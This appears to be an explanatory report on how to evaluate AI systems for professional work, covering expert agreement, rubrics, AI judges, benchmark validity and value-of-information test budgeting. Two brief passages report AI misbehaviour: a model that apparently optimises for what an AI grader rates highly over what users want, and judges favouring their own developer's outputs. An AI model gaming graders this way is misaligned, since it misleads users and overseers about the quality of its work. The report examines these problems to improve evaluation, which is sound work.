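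So a model can lose many comparisons and still produce a lot of usable work, which affects any estimate of savings. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals did. But if an expert checks each piece once and redoes every piece that isn't better than the human version, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. That figure understates the speedup if a company would accept many of the losing pieces. However, it also leaves out the losses from a catastrophic mistake, which in some jobs could easily exceed all the savings.

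### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often two experts agreed about the same piece of AI work. They gave a verdict of 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts, H₁ and H₂, is:

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

For example, suppose two engineers each make the same four comparisons. They agree on two and choose opposite winners on one. On the last, one engineer prefers the AI's work and the other calls a tie. Their agreement is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4, or 62.5%.

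The experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, while two people who chose winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The experts' error rate can be lower than their 29% disagreement rate, because only one of them has to be wrong for two to disagree. If every comparison had a right answer, nobody called a tie and the experts made mistakes independently, each expert would have to be right about 82% of the time to produce 71% agreement. A majority of three experts would then be right about 92% of the time.

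The experts may instead have wanted different things. One might value a short report while another wants every assumption spelled out, in which case averaging more opinions wouldn't bring anyone closer to a right answer. Evaluators can't tell from the percentage alone which explanation is right, so they should also collect the reasons for each verdict. If one grader found a wrong total that the other missed, the first can point it out. But the person who asked for the report should settle a dispute about length.

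Experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. This fits the idea that experts agree about clear failures, but it also means comparisons become less decisive as models approach professional level. An agreement rate measured on last year's models may therefore be too high for newer ones.

### Whether the grader's task resembles the job

Good grading can't make up for a test that leaves out part of the job. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the chip and AI industries, criticised GDPval for this in November 2026. Under30CEO reports the objection that each GDPval prompt gives the model every detail it needs, while workers spend much of their time finding out what they need to know.

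OpenAI had acknowledged this in the original paper and had also run a small experiment. It cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower with the shorter prompts, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. This is better evidence for the objection than a comparison with another benchmark, because the tasks stayed the same.

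Other benchmarks make finding the context part of the task. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* contrasts GDPval's prompts and reference files with APEX-Agents, a benchmark whose simulated workplaces contain many files and applications that are irrelevant to the task. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced SemiAnalysis's own alternative, with a top score of 12%. In one of the benchmark's finance tasks, a model has to search about 2,000 files on a private equity deal.

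The difference between this 12% and the 47.6% on GDPval shouldn't be put down to missing context, because GDPx has different tasks, deliberately covers only the fields where its designers expect AI to earn the most, and doesn't measure how often a model matches a professional. The 12% also may not be the share of tasks that the best model completed, since menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields use pass-or-fail grades and others a continuous scale. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the lead by late November.

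If the booking company's AI system will have to find the facts about a design on its own in real work, the company should test it with the same messy folders and old emails that a new employee would get.

### Grading against a written list

An expert who writes a rubric decides in advance what a good answer must contain, so they don't have to read every answer. Somebody with less expertise, or an AI model, can then check answers against each item in the rubric.

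Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combined rubrics with comparisons in a benchmark of long office projects. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects, with nearly 2,000 source files that include thousands of emails and chat messages, some of which contradict each other. Each piece of work gets three kinds of grade:

- A rubric checks whether the model followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Each item is pass or fail.
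- A comparison with another model's work determines which analysis is more thorough and better supported.
- A separate comparison determines which work looks more professional.

Keeping these grades separate makes it possible to spot work that looks polished but is wrong. At the June 2026 launch, Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first on presentation, but Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and the quality of analysis. Both models also inspected images of their finished documents far more often than most other models, which probably helped their presentation but wouldn't by itself correct a faulty conclusion.

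Fable 5 met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. If every criterion is necessary, the 3% figure matters to anyone who hopes to use the work without checking it. But it shows very little about what the models could do on the other 97% of tasks.

Nearly every piece of work failed under all-or-nothing scoring, so partial credit gives a much fuller picture. Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files that a model had to read to pass each check. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked some requirements.

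These results also support SemiAnalysis's objection to GDPval, because models did worse when they had to gather more of the context. Checks that need many files may also be harder in other ways, so gathering context may not account for the whole 15-point drop.

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* had Claude Sonnet 5.5 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on its combined rating, with overlapping margins of error. That rating ranks models against each other, so a buyer can't tell from it what share of the tasks either model now completes in full. The 3% therefore shouldn't be read as a limit on current models.

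### When a rubric gets it wrong

Rubric writers can't foresee every good or bad answer. The UK's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it tested whether language models could write useful instructions for laboratory work. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a test in which models from 2024 had to explain how to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants.

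An AI model graded each answer from 0 to 10. An answer earned a score only if it met all the requirements for that score and every lower one, so the grader stopped at the first requirement the answer missed. Scores of 5 or more meant the instructions could feasibly work. The grader also awarded partial credit for each requirement separately, because two answers could both score 2 for lacking the same component even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8.

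The AI grader scored each answer ten times, and the researchers took the median. Human experts then reviewed a small sample of the answers it had called feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the rubric required the instructions to name a particular piece of genetic material, while the AI grader tended to accept a general description. Taking the median made the scores more consistent, but it couldn't correct a mistake that the grader made in nearly every run.

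The experts had stuck closely to the rubric, so this disagreement didn't show whether the missing name would have ruined the experiment. The researchers could make the requirement more explicit, or remove it if the experts decided it was unnecessary. A rubric makes this kind of revision easier than a single overall grade does, because people can see which requirement they disagree about. But the researchers found that little of the work of refining one rubric carried over to the next task.

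A valid method that isn't in the rubric may also get a low score, and an error that nobody anticipated may not lower the score at all. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA addresses one kind of unanticipated error. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, work that contains a material hallucination, meaning an important invented claim, gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. The booking company could add a similar rule to its rubric for design reviews, so that even a well-written review scores zero if it would lead to the loss of customer data.

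### How a pass mark can hide progress

A very strict pass mark can also make steady improvement look like no improvement at all. Suppose a task has 14 requirements, and a model has the same chance of meeting each of them, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all 14 is that chance multiplied by itself 14 times:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
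|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Raising the share of requirements a model meets from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but it barely changes the number of perfect attempts. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds little more than one requirement per attempt on average, yet a model that usually failed to meet every requirement now usually succeeds. Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands the goal may miss several at once, but the same pattern can appear.

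When twelve models tried to reproduce the 2018 AI safety experiment, only the partial scores showed progress before GPT-5. GPT-3.5 could write a basic program to classify digits but got the rest of the experiment wrong. GPT-4 Turbo often left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. In one of its three attempts, o1 wrote a real version of the search method the experiment needed. Almost none of these attempts would have been useful to a researcher, who might have concluded from several generations of failures that models weren't improving at the task.

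Many people judge AI research ability informally, by asking each new model for research ideas and seeing whether any are worth pursuing. This can hide progress, just as METR's useful-or-not verdicts on AI-designed evaluations can. But partial progress doesn't guarantee eventual success, since a model could learn to meet the thirteen easy requirements and remain stuck on the fourteenth. Evaluators should therefore look at which requirements models are getting better at meeting, as well as how many.

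Whether to give partial credit or count only fully acceptable work depends on the decision the score will inform. A forecaster measuring how fast models are improving needs partial credit, but a company that plans to act on an AI system's work without fixing it needs to know how often all of the work is good enough.

### Asking researchers to judge their own questions

New research has no published original for a grader to compare it with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues therefore used graders who had already worked on the same questions. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the research in both cases. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar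 results.

A grader who checked only whether the code ran would have missed the problem. The authors were much better placed to notice it because they knew the question in detail and had seen how some approaches turned out. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, they had received at least some feedback on this problem, which an outside expert reading the result for an afternoon would not have had. The papers were also unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

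The same closeness could make the authors less fair. Someone who has spent a year on one approach may undervalue a different one or expect more detail than a reviewer would. The authors' verdicts on the agents' work would be easier to interpret if they had also judged attempts by other human researchers. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected many human solutions too. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents produce acceptable research. The study is good evidence that completing the engineering doesn't guarantee a worthwhile result, but an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show how close the agents came to succeeding.

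### AI models as judges

Expert grading is so slow that evaluators increasingly use AI models as graders instead. They usually justify this by measuring how often the model agrees with people. In GDPval, the automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement if nobody called a tie, so the automated grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin.

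Some AI judges have agreed with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* contains 1,100 questions in finance and law, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria, some of which subtract points for harmful advice. The AI judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. This suggests that the judge could replace an expert in checking those criteria without much loss of consistency. It doesn't show that an answer which meets the criteria is good advice, because the judge and the experts used the same rubrics.

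A model judge can also agree with experts most of the time and still be seriously biased. Suppose the booking company's engineers would accept 80 out of 100 design reviews from each of two AI systems. The judge agrees with them on 90 of each system's reviews, so it looks equally reliable for both. But its errors are accepting ten of the first system's bad reviews and rejecting ten of the second's good ones. It therefore scores the systems at 90% and 70%, and the company would choose the first even though its engineers would accept equally many reviews from each.

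There is some evidence of this favouritism. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts when grading work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier research in which models often rated their own answers higher. Evaluators can check for the problem by measuring the grader's agreement with experts for each system, rather than only on average, and by checking whether its mistakes favour that system.

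A bias that the judge shares with people is harder to find because it increases agreement. If engineers and a model judge both score long, confident reviews too highly, they will often agree, and comparing them more won't reveal the bias. The company could test for this by planting errors, for example by taking a sound review, removing its warning about losing customer records, and improving the writing. If the engineers and the judge both score the new version higher, their agreement is not a reason to trust either of them.

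Using several judges reduces mistakes that only one of them makes, but it won't remove a preference they share. Training a system to satisfy a judge can make the problem worse, as training on any proxy can. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would regard highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but evaluators could test it by comparing a model judge's grades with grades from experts who haven't seen the model's.

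### How many human grades a judge can replace

An evaluator can try to correct for an AI judge's known bias. The judge grades a very large number of answers, people grade a small random sample of them, and the evaluator uses the sample to estimate how the judge's grades relate to the human ones. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half.

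For answers that are either right or wrong, the calculation depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, written as ρ. With n human labels and an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge, the labels are worth:

n / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is zero, the judge adds nothing. If ρ² is 0.5, each human label is worth two.

Suppose the AI system's design reviews are acceptable 80% of the time, and the judge's verdicts are also correct 80% of the time. In the most helpful case, all of the judge's mistakes go in the same direction. Out of 100 reviews, it might sort them like this:

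| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good review** | 60 | 20 |
| **Bad review** | 0 | 20 |

Without the judge, the uncertainty per human label, measured as a variance, is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With the judge, the 60% of reviews that it accepts add no uncertainty, since all of them are good. Half of the 40% that it rejects are good, so the remaining variance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Each human label therefore adds as much precision as 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6 labels would without the judge. If an engineer grades 30 reviews, the company's estimate is as precise as if she had graded 48 without the judge. Its margin of error shrinks from about 14 percentage points to about 11, however many thousands of reviews the judge reads.

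This is the best possible pattern of errors for a judge that is right 80% of the time. If the judge accepts ten of the bad reviews and rejects ten of the good ones, its accuracy is the same, but the 30 grades are only as informative as about 35 would be without the judge. Dorner and colleagues also found smaller savings in their experiments than the theoretical limit allows. The limit rises with the accuracy of the model being evaluated and approaches a factor of two only when that model is almost always right.

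A judge might be no more accurate than the model it grades, and yes-or-no questions are the simplest example. A judge that grades by answering the question itself will grade correctly exactly when its own answer is right. Judges commonly have this problem when a developer releases a model that is better than every existing one, because any available judge would do worse than the new model on the same questions.

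A judge can do much better if checking is easier than doing the work. For example, a fairly weak model with an answer key can grade a much stronger one. If the judge in the example were right 95% of the time, and its only mistakes were rejecting five good reviews, the 30 human grades would be as useful as 120 without the judge. The company might get closer to this by asking the judge specific questions, such as whether a review mentions backups, but it would then learn only about the errors it asked about.

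The limit also assumes that the engineer grades a random sample. She can sometimes do better by choosing which reviews to grade, for instance by concentrating on those the judge rejected. She would still have to grade some of the accepted ones to find out whether she could trust the judge about them.

The calculation also treats the human labels as correct, which is a problem for fuzzy tasks. An AI grader that perfectly copied the senior engineer's judgments would let the company grade as many design reviews as it liked, but it would also repeat her mistakes about how databases turn out three years later.

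## Choosing what to test with a limited budget

An engineer is leaving the booking company, which has a month to decide whether an AI system can take over her work. Each expert grade costs an afternoon, so the company can't test everything she did. It can choose its tests in four steps:

1. State the decision, and the claim about the system that the decision depends on.
2. Define the capability in that claim before looking for a test.
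3. List the work, and weight each part by how often it comes up and how much harm a failure does.
4. Give each part the best test available, or record it as untested.

The first step comes from *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The second combines a measurement framework from Microsoft researchers with a large review of benchmarks. Steps three and four combine ordinary risk analysis with research on proxies, graders and field trials. Nobody has tested whether evaluators who follow this combined sequence make better decisions.

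### The decision and the claim it needs

"Is the system good at software maintenance?" is too vague to test. If the company is choosing between two AI systems, it only needs to know which would do the work better. If it wants to deploy the system's bug fixes without an engineer reading them, it needs to know how often those fixes cause problems. If it wants to leave the engineer's post empty, it needs to know how well the system would do everything she did.

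Many decisions require only a narrow claim about what an AI can do. Epoch AI's polling shows that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. A company that plans to do the same can leave the rest of the job untested.

A claim about an AI system needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish criteria that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, from constructs that can't, such as mathematical reasoning. Solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately is reasonable evidence that a system can also answer the textbook questions, because the problems use similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

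A test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. The Olympiad score can still be useful even though it can't establish human-level reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policymakers' guide to the same framework, therefore starts by identifying the exact claim.

At the booking company, "fixes at least 85% of reported bugs" is a claim about a criterion, and "has good engineering judgement" is a claim about a construct. Before testing, the company should write down which results would lead it to keep the post and which would lead it to close the post. If every plausible result leads to the same choice, the company doesn't need the test.

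### Defining the capability

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, offer a template for saying what a test measures: the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Each of those four elements needs a precise definition, then a procedure that puts the definition into practice. Only then does anyone apply the procedure and get a number. For the company's design reviews, the definitions and procedures might look like this:

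| | Definition | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Amount** | Share of reviews that are sound | Percentage of a graded sample, with a margin of error |
| **Concept** | A sound review catches every flaw that would lose data or stop bookings for an hour | Two engineers list the flaws in each proposal, then check the review against the list |
| **Instances** | A review, with the proposal and files the system saw | Save all of these together for the graders |
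| **Population** | Proposals that the company's engineers make in a normal year | Draw 30 at random from last year's proposals |

Evaluators who define only the concept they want to measure can still test it on the wrong population of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a search system whose answers sometimes contain stereotypes. If testers estimate how often this happens from prompts they wrote to provoke it, they will vastly overestimate how often ordinary users see it. The booking company would make a similar mistake if it tested its review system on last year's thirty worst proposals. That might be a good test of whether the system can find serious flaws, but it wouldn't show how often its reviews are sound in a normal week.

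The company can also change its definitions once testing starts. For example, if the two engineers keep disagreeing about whether a flaw would stop bookings for an hour, the company can choose a clearer definition.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't help anyone decide what to measure or what decision the result should inform. An evaluator has to identify that decision first, because they could define "sound review" perfectly and still measure something that makes no difference to whether the company replaces the engineer.

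### How well existing benchmarks define what they measure

An evaluator who wants to save money will look for an existing benchmark with the right name. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give reasons for caution. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed these down to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and had 29 experts review them. They found that:

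- 78% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which means comparing an answer with a fixed correct one.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

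Definitions matter because most tasks require several skills at once. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is supposed to test reasoning, but a model can also fail by misreading the question or getting the arithmetic wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such skills separately. The choice of tasks can also limit what a benchmark shows. If its designers borrow questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, and a high score won't predict how a model handles harder numbers.

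The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that AI companies published on their own. The 29 experts divided the papers among themselves, so most papers had only one main reviewer. In a sample of 46 papers with two reviewers each, the reviewers agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of a few points wouldn't change the overall findings.

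A benchmark's label can be a poor guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two reasoning benchmarks mostly ranked the models no more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, which suggests that the two labels don't mark distinct abilities. Benchmarks that shared the label of a safety concept, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently, so they may not measure the same thing.

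A benchmark's label can be misleading, as with the bias benchmark BBQ. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Ranking models by their BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

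Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format also predicted similar rankings, about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. So if the booking company has one AI model grade both design reviews and product plans, the two scores might rise together because of the grader.

Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make most capability benchmarks rank models alike even if they measure different things. Their results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, but they are a good reason to read twenty of a benchmark's tasks before relying on its name. The method can also confirm real distinctions. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and benchmarks for refusing harmless ones ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers would have expected.

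### Listing and weighting the work

Last year's records are a better starting point for the company's list than a public database of occupations, because they describe its own work better. The company should add tasks that left no record, such as answering a colleague's question about whether an idea is feasible. These tasks are often fuzzy, and an evaluator who works only from the bug tracker will miss them.

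Any overall score depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a rule for adding up the results, such as the fraction completed. If half of a benchmark's tasks are easy bugs, they make up half of the score, whatever their share of real work. The ADeLe Team, which promotes rating questions on 18 scales, similarly objects that using such scores means assuming the test matches the conditions in which people will use the system.

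The company can avoid both problems by using its own weights. It must first decide whether to count jobs or hours. If bug fixes make up 60% of the jobs but only 30% of the hours, an average over jobs would make a system that is good at fixing bugs look twice as useful as it is for saving time. Counting jobs is usually better, though, for estimating how many mistakes the system will make.

Each part needs a second weight for how much harm a typical failure does. A failed bug fix may annoy a few customers for a day, while a bad product decision can waste months of work. These weights will be rough guesses, but leaving them out means assuming that every failure is equally harmful.

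Measuring the average cost of mistakes can miss rare disasters. Suppose the system has fixed 300 bugs without deleting any customer records. It could still delete records in as many as 1% of fixes, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of deleting none in 300 fixes. If losing the records would bankrupt the company, 1% is far too high. Testing the system on thousands more ordinary bugs would lower this upper limit slowly, so the company should instead build test cases in which deleting records is an easy mistake to make.

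Tasks within one part can also differ a lot. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* recommends tracking how well the tests cover any feature that affects success. For example, the company could record whether each bug report says how to reproduce the problem. If the system does much worse on reports that don't, they should make up about the same share of the test as they do of the real work.

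### Choosing a kind of test for each part

A direct test is best when someone can score the outcome itself before the company has to decide. Otherwise, a proxy may do if someone has checked that it predicts the outcome for similar AI systems. Without such a proxy, an expert can grade the work for visible mistakes. If the claim is about what people achieve with the system, the company needs a field trial, however good the other tests are.

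For the maintenance job, this might lead to the following plan:

| What the company wants to know | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether fixes for bugs that come with tests work | Direct test | A program can score them in seconds |
| How many hours of repair those fixes will need | Proxy, such as the time another engineer needs to change the code | The repairs come later, but past AI fixes may show whether the proxy predicts them |
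| Whether design reviews are sound | Expert grading | Engineers can see some serious mistakes in the text |
| How much time the remaining engineers save | Field trial | It depends on how they use the system |
| Whether it chooses the right products to build | Untested | Nobody sees what the rejected options would have earned |

If the company has no records of past AI fixes to check the proxy against, it should mark the second row "untested" too. Otherwise, a proxy score would look as trustworthy as one from a direct test. "Untested" shouldn't count as a failure, because the system might make excellent product decisions.

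Company records can mislead as well, because engineers may already give the AI system the jobs they expect it to do well. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, correct for this by running models on a random sample of requests. But random sampling doesn't correct bias in the grading, such as a preference for long answers.

### From separate scores to an overall range

Suppose the company has finished its first round of tests. All the numbers in this example are invented:

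| Part of the work | Share of jobs | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work, such as fixing bugs | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Design reviews graded by experts | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Product decisions | 15% | Untested | 0% to 15% |
| **Whole job** | **100%** | | **66.5% to 81.5%** |

The system's overall success rate is 66.5% (54% + 12.5%) if it fails at every product decision and 81.5% if it gets every one right. A seller who advertised the system with its 90% score on bugs would therefore overstate its success on the whole job by at least 8.5 percentage points.

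The company could narrow the range by assuming that the system does as well on product decisions as on design reviews, which would make the overall rate 74%. Anyone who relies on that figure should know that it is an extrapolation, because the company tested no product decisions. If another engineer can take over the product decisions, the company doesn't need the assumption. It can limit its claim to the jobs it tested, which make up 85% of the total and have a success rate of 66.5 / 85, or about 78%.

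The range also leaves out any error in the test scores. If the 90% comes from 300 bugs and the 50% from 30 design reviews, their margins of error from chance alone are about 3 and 18 percentage points. Including this uncertainty widens the range to roughly 62% to 86%. Most of the extra width comes from the design reviews, although they are only a quarter of the jobs.

Another problem with adding these scores is that success means something different in each. A bug fix succeeds if it passes its tests, while a design review succeeds if an engineer can see no serious mistake in it. The company should keep the separate rows next to any total, such as an overall 70%, so that readers can see what "success" meant in each.

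### When a small untested part decides the matter

The range gives every failure the same weight. Now suppose that each failure has a cost, and consider 100 jobs:

| | Failures | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bug fixes | 6 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| 25 design reviews | 12.5 | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| 15 product decisions | 0 to 15 | $20,000 | $0 to $300,000 |

Suppose also that giving all 100 jobs to the AI system would save $150,000 in pay, after allowing for mistakes the engineer would have made herself. Failures on tested work cost $62,000, which leaves the company $88,000 ahead. Each bad product decision costs another $20,000, so the company still comes out ahead if four of the 15 decisions are bad but loses money if five are.

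So the system needs to get at least about 71% of product decisions right, and the company has no evidence about whether it does. Product decisions are 15% of the jobs but cause 83% of the cost in the worst case. Raising the success rate on bugs to 100% would gain the company only $12,000, which is less than the cost of one bad product decision.

If a bad product decision cost only $5,000, the company would come out $13,000 ahead even if the system got all 15 wrong, so it could hand over the whole job without testing its product decisions. It would probably still prefer to have a person make them.

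### When the evidence already settles a choice

Khosravi and Huo use the same idea to choose between AI models. They begin with the choice that looks best, then lower its scores and raise every competitor's scores as far as the evidence allows. If the original choice still wins, further testing can't change it. They designed the method for companies that assign different models to different kinds of work within a fixed budget, but it also works for choosing between two systems.

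Suppose a second system succeeds on 80% of bugs and 60% of design reviews. Its total on the tested work is 48% + 15% = 63%, compared with 66.5% for the first system. The choice between them is still not settled, because the second system could finish ahead, 78% to 66.5%, if it got every product decision right and the first got them all wrong.

The company can also calculate how much better the second system would have to be at product decisions to reverse the result. The first system leads by 3.5 percentage points, and product decisions are 15% of the work, so the second would have to be more than 3.5 / 0.15, or about 23 points, better at them. Checking for a gap that large is much easier than measuring how good either system is at product decisions. If an engineer reads ten product plans from each and can't see much difference, the company has a reasonable case for choosing the first.

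For the same reason, a flawed test can still be good enough for comparing systems, as the original ImageNet scores were. If the grader scores both systems' design reviews 10 points too high, the gap between their scores stays the same.

Evidence rarely settles the choice this way. Khosravi and Huo estimated how far proxies can be wrong by comparing clicks with likes in records from a recommendation service. With that much uncertainty, the evidence settled only one of 210 simulated choices between language models. Clicks on recommendations are very different from expert grades of office work, so we can't treat 1 in 210 as a general rate. But even under the tightest budget they reported, the proxy error was nearly three times the maximum at which the typical choice could be settled, so the company would need much better proxies for the answer to change.

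### Which test to buy next

When a decision isn't settled, the company can compare possible tests by their value of information:

value of a test = expected result if the company tests first − expected result if it decides now

A test is worth running if this value is greater than its cost. The value can't be negative, because the company can always ignore the result, but it is zero if no result would change the decision.

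Suppose the company is deciding whether to hand over the whole job to the system. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is good at product decisions and gets two out of 15 wrong, and a 50% chance that it is bad at them and gets eight wrong. Handing over the job would gain the company $48,000 in the first case and lose it $72,000 in the second, for an average loss of $12,000. Without further evidence, the company should keep the engineer's post, where it neither gains nor loses.

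**A noisy test of product decisions.** The company asks the system to make ten past product decisions and has its managers grade the reasoning. Suppose this test identifies correctly whether the system is good or bad only 70% of the time. After a good result, the expected gain from handing over the job is:

0.7 × $48,000 − 0.3 × $72,000 = $12,000

After a bad result, the company keeps the post. A good result comes up half the time, so the test is worth $6,000. If the managers' time costs $2,500, the company should run the test.

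**A precise test of bug fixing.** For $500, the company could test the AI on another 1,000 bugs. Even a perfect record would only raise the expected result from a loss of $12,000 to zero, so no result could make handing over the job look profitable. This test is therefore worth nothing for the decision, even though it is cheaper and much more accurate.

A noisy test isn't always worth buying. If the managers' grades were right only 60% of the time, the expected gain after a good result would be 0.6 × $48,000 − 0.4 × $72,000 = $0, and the test would be worthless. The company's starting beliefs matter too. If it were already 80% sure that the system was bad at product decisions, even a good result from the 70% test wouldn't change its decision, so it should keep the post without testing.

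A different decision can reverse the order. Suppose the company has hired an engineer to do the design reviews and make the product decisions, and only needs to know whether the AI system's bug fixes can go live without anyone reading them. It calculates that this is worthwhile if at least 92% of the fixes succeed. The first 300 bugs gave a success rate between about 87% and 93%. Testing another 2,000 would reduce the margin of error to just over one percentage point, which would probably be enough to tell whether the fixes meet the threshold. A test of product decisions would now be worth nothing, because the engineer will make those decisions whatever the result.

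*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes a related proposal for large evaluations, where a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. Evaluators would stop testing wherever they already know a model's performance precisely enough, and focus on where they are still uncertain. This is better than spending the same amount on every task. But the company may be very uncertain about things that don't affect its choice, such as how well the system writes jokes, so it should also ask whether each result could change that choice.

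The same reasoning applies within one kind of work. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives rules for choosing which pieces of work should get an expensive rating in addition to a cheap automated one, until the budget runs out. Once the company has decided that design reviews are worth testing, it could use such a rule to divide its engineers' time among them.

The value of information also limits how much to spend on testing in total. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker suggests thinking of benchmarking budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. That may suit a developer whose tests serve many purposes, but the booking company can calculate a ceiling directly. A perfect test for guiding product decisions would let it gain $48,000 in the half of cases where the system is good, so no test used for those decisions can be worth more than $24,000.

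The probabilities in these calculations are guesses, and a company that wants a particular answer can choose numbers that produce it. Companies should therefore repeat the calculation with several different starting probabilities. If a test is worth paying for under most of them, the exact guess doesn't matter much.

### Collecting fuzzy tasks from finished work

Value of information often favours tests of fuzzy work, but evaluators have few such tasks and grading them is expensive. The 2026 LessWrong post that defined fuzzy tasks proposes collecting them while engineers do their normal jobs. Someone who has just finished a piece of work already knows what was difficult about it, so they can grade another attempt much faster than an outsider could. The proposal works like this:

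1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a short note about what they intend to do.
2. They do the work as usual and save the result.
3. An AI model turns the note into full instructions and drafts criteria for grading. The engineer or someone else checks both.
4. An AI system gets the saved starting point and the instructions, and attempts the same job.
5. A model judge grades the attempt against the criteria, or the engineer grades it directly.

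The engineer can judge the AI system's work by whether it could literally replace their own. The proposal estimates that this judgement will take less than 5% of the time spent creating the task. It also suggests keeping the total cost of grading a task over its lifetime to about the cost of having a person do the task. At 5% per grade, that allows about 20 grades.

For example, if a design review took an engineer four hours, one grade should take about 12 minutes. She could then grade 30 attempts in six hours, instead of spending 30 afternoons reviewing unfamiliar proposals. Clear failures would take less time, and borderline work would take more.

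The 5% is a rough target. The proposal mentions ongoing experiments with the method but reports no measured grading times. Drafting good grading criteria is also somewhat difficult and needs human attention, according to the proposal. Some work, such as writing strategy documents or doing exploratory research, suits neither automated criteria nor quick human grading, so the method would still leave out the fuzziest tasks.

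Writing the instructions afterwards could also make a task less fuzzy than the original work was. Suppose an engineer's first note says "make the booking page feel faster". After two days, she discovers that a slow search of old bookings is causing the delay, and she fixes it. If the full instructions ask the AI system to speed up the search, the system no longer has to find the cause, which was the hardest part of the job. The company can check for this by having the system attempt the task twice, once with the full instructions and once with only the original note. A far better result with the full instructions would suggest that much of the difficulty lay in working out what to do.

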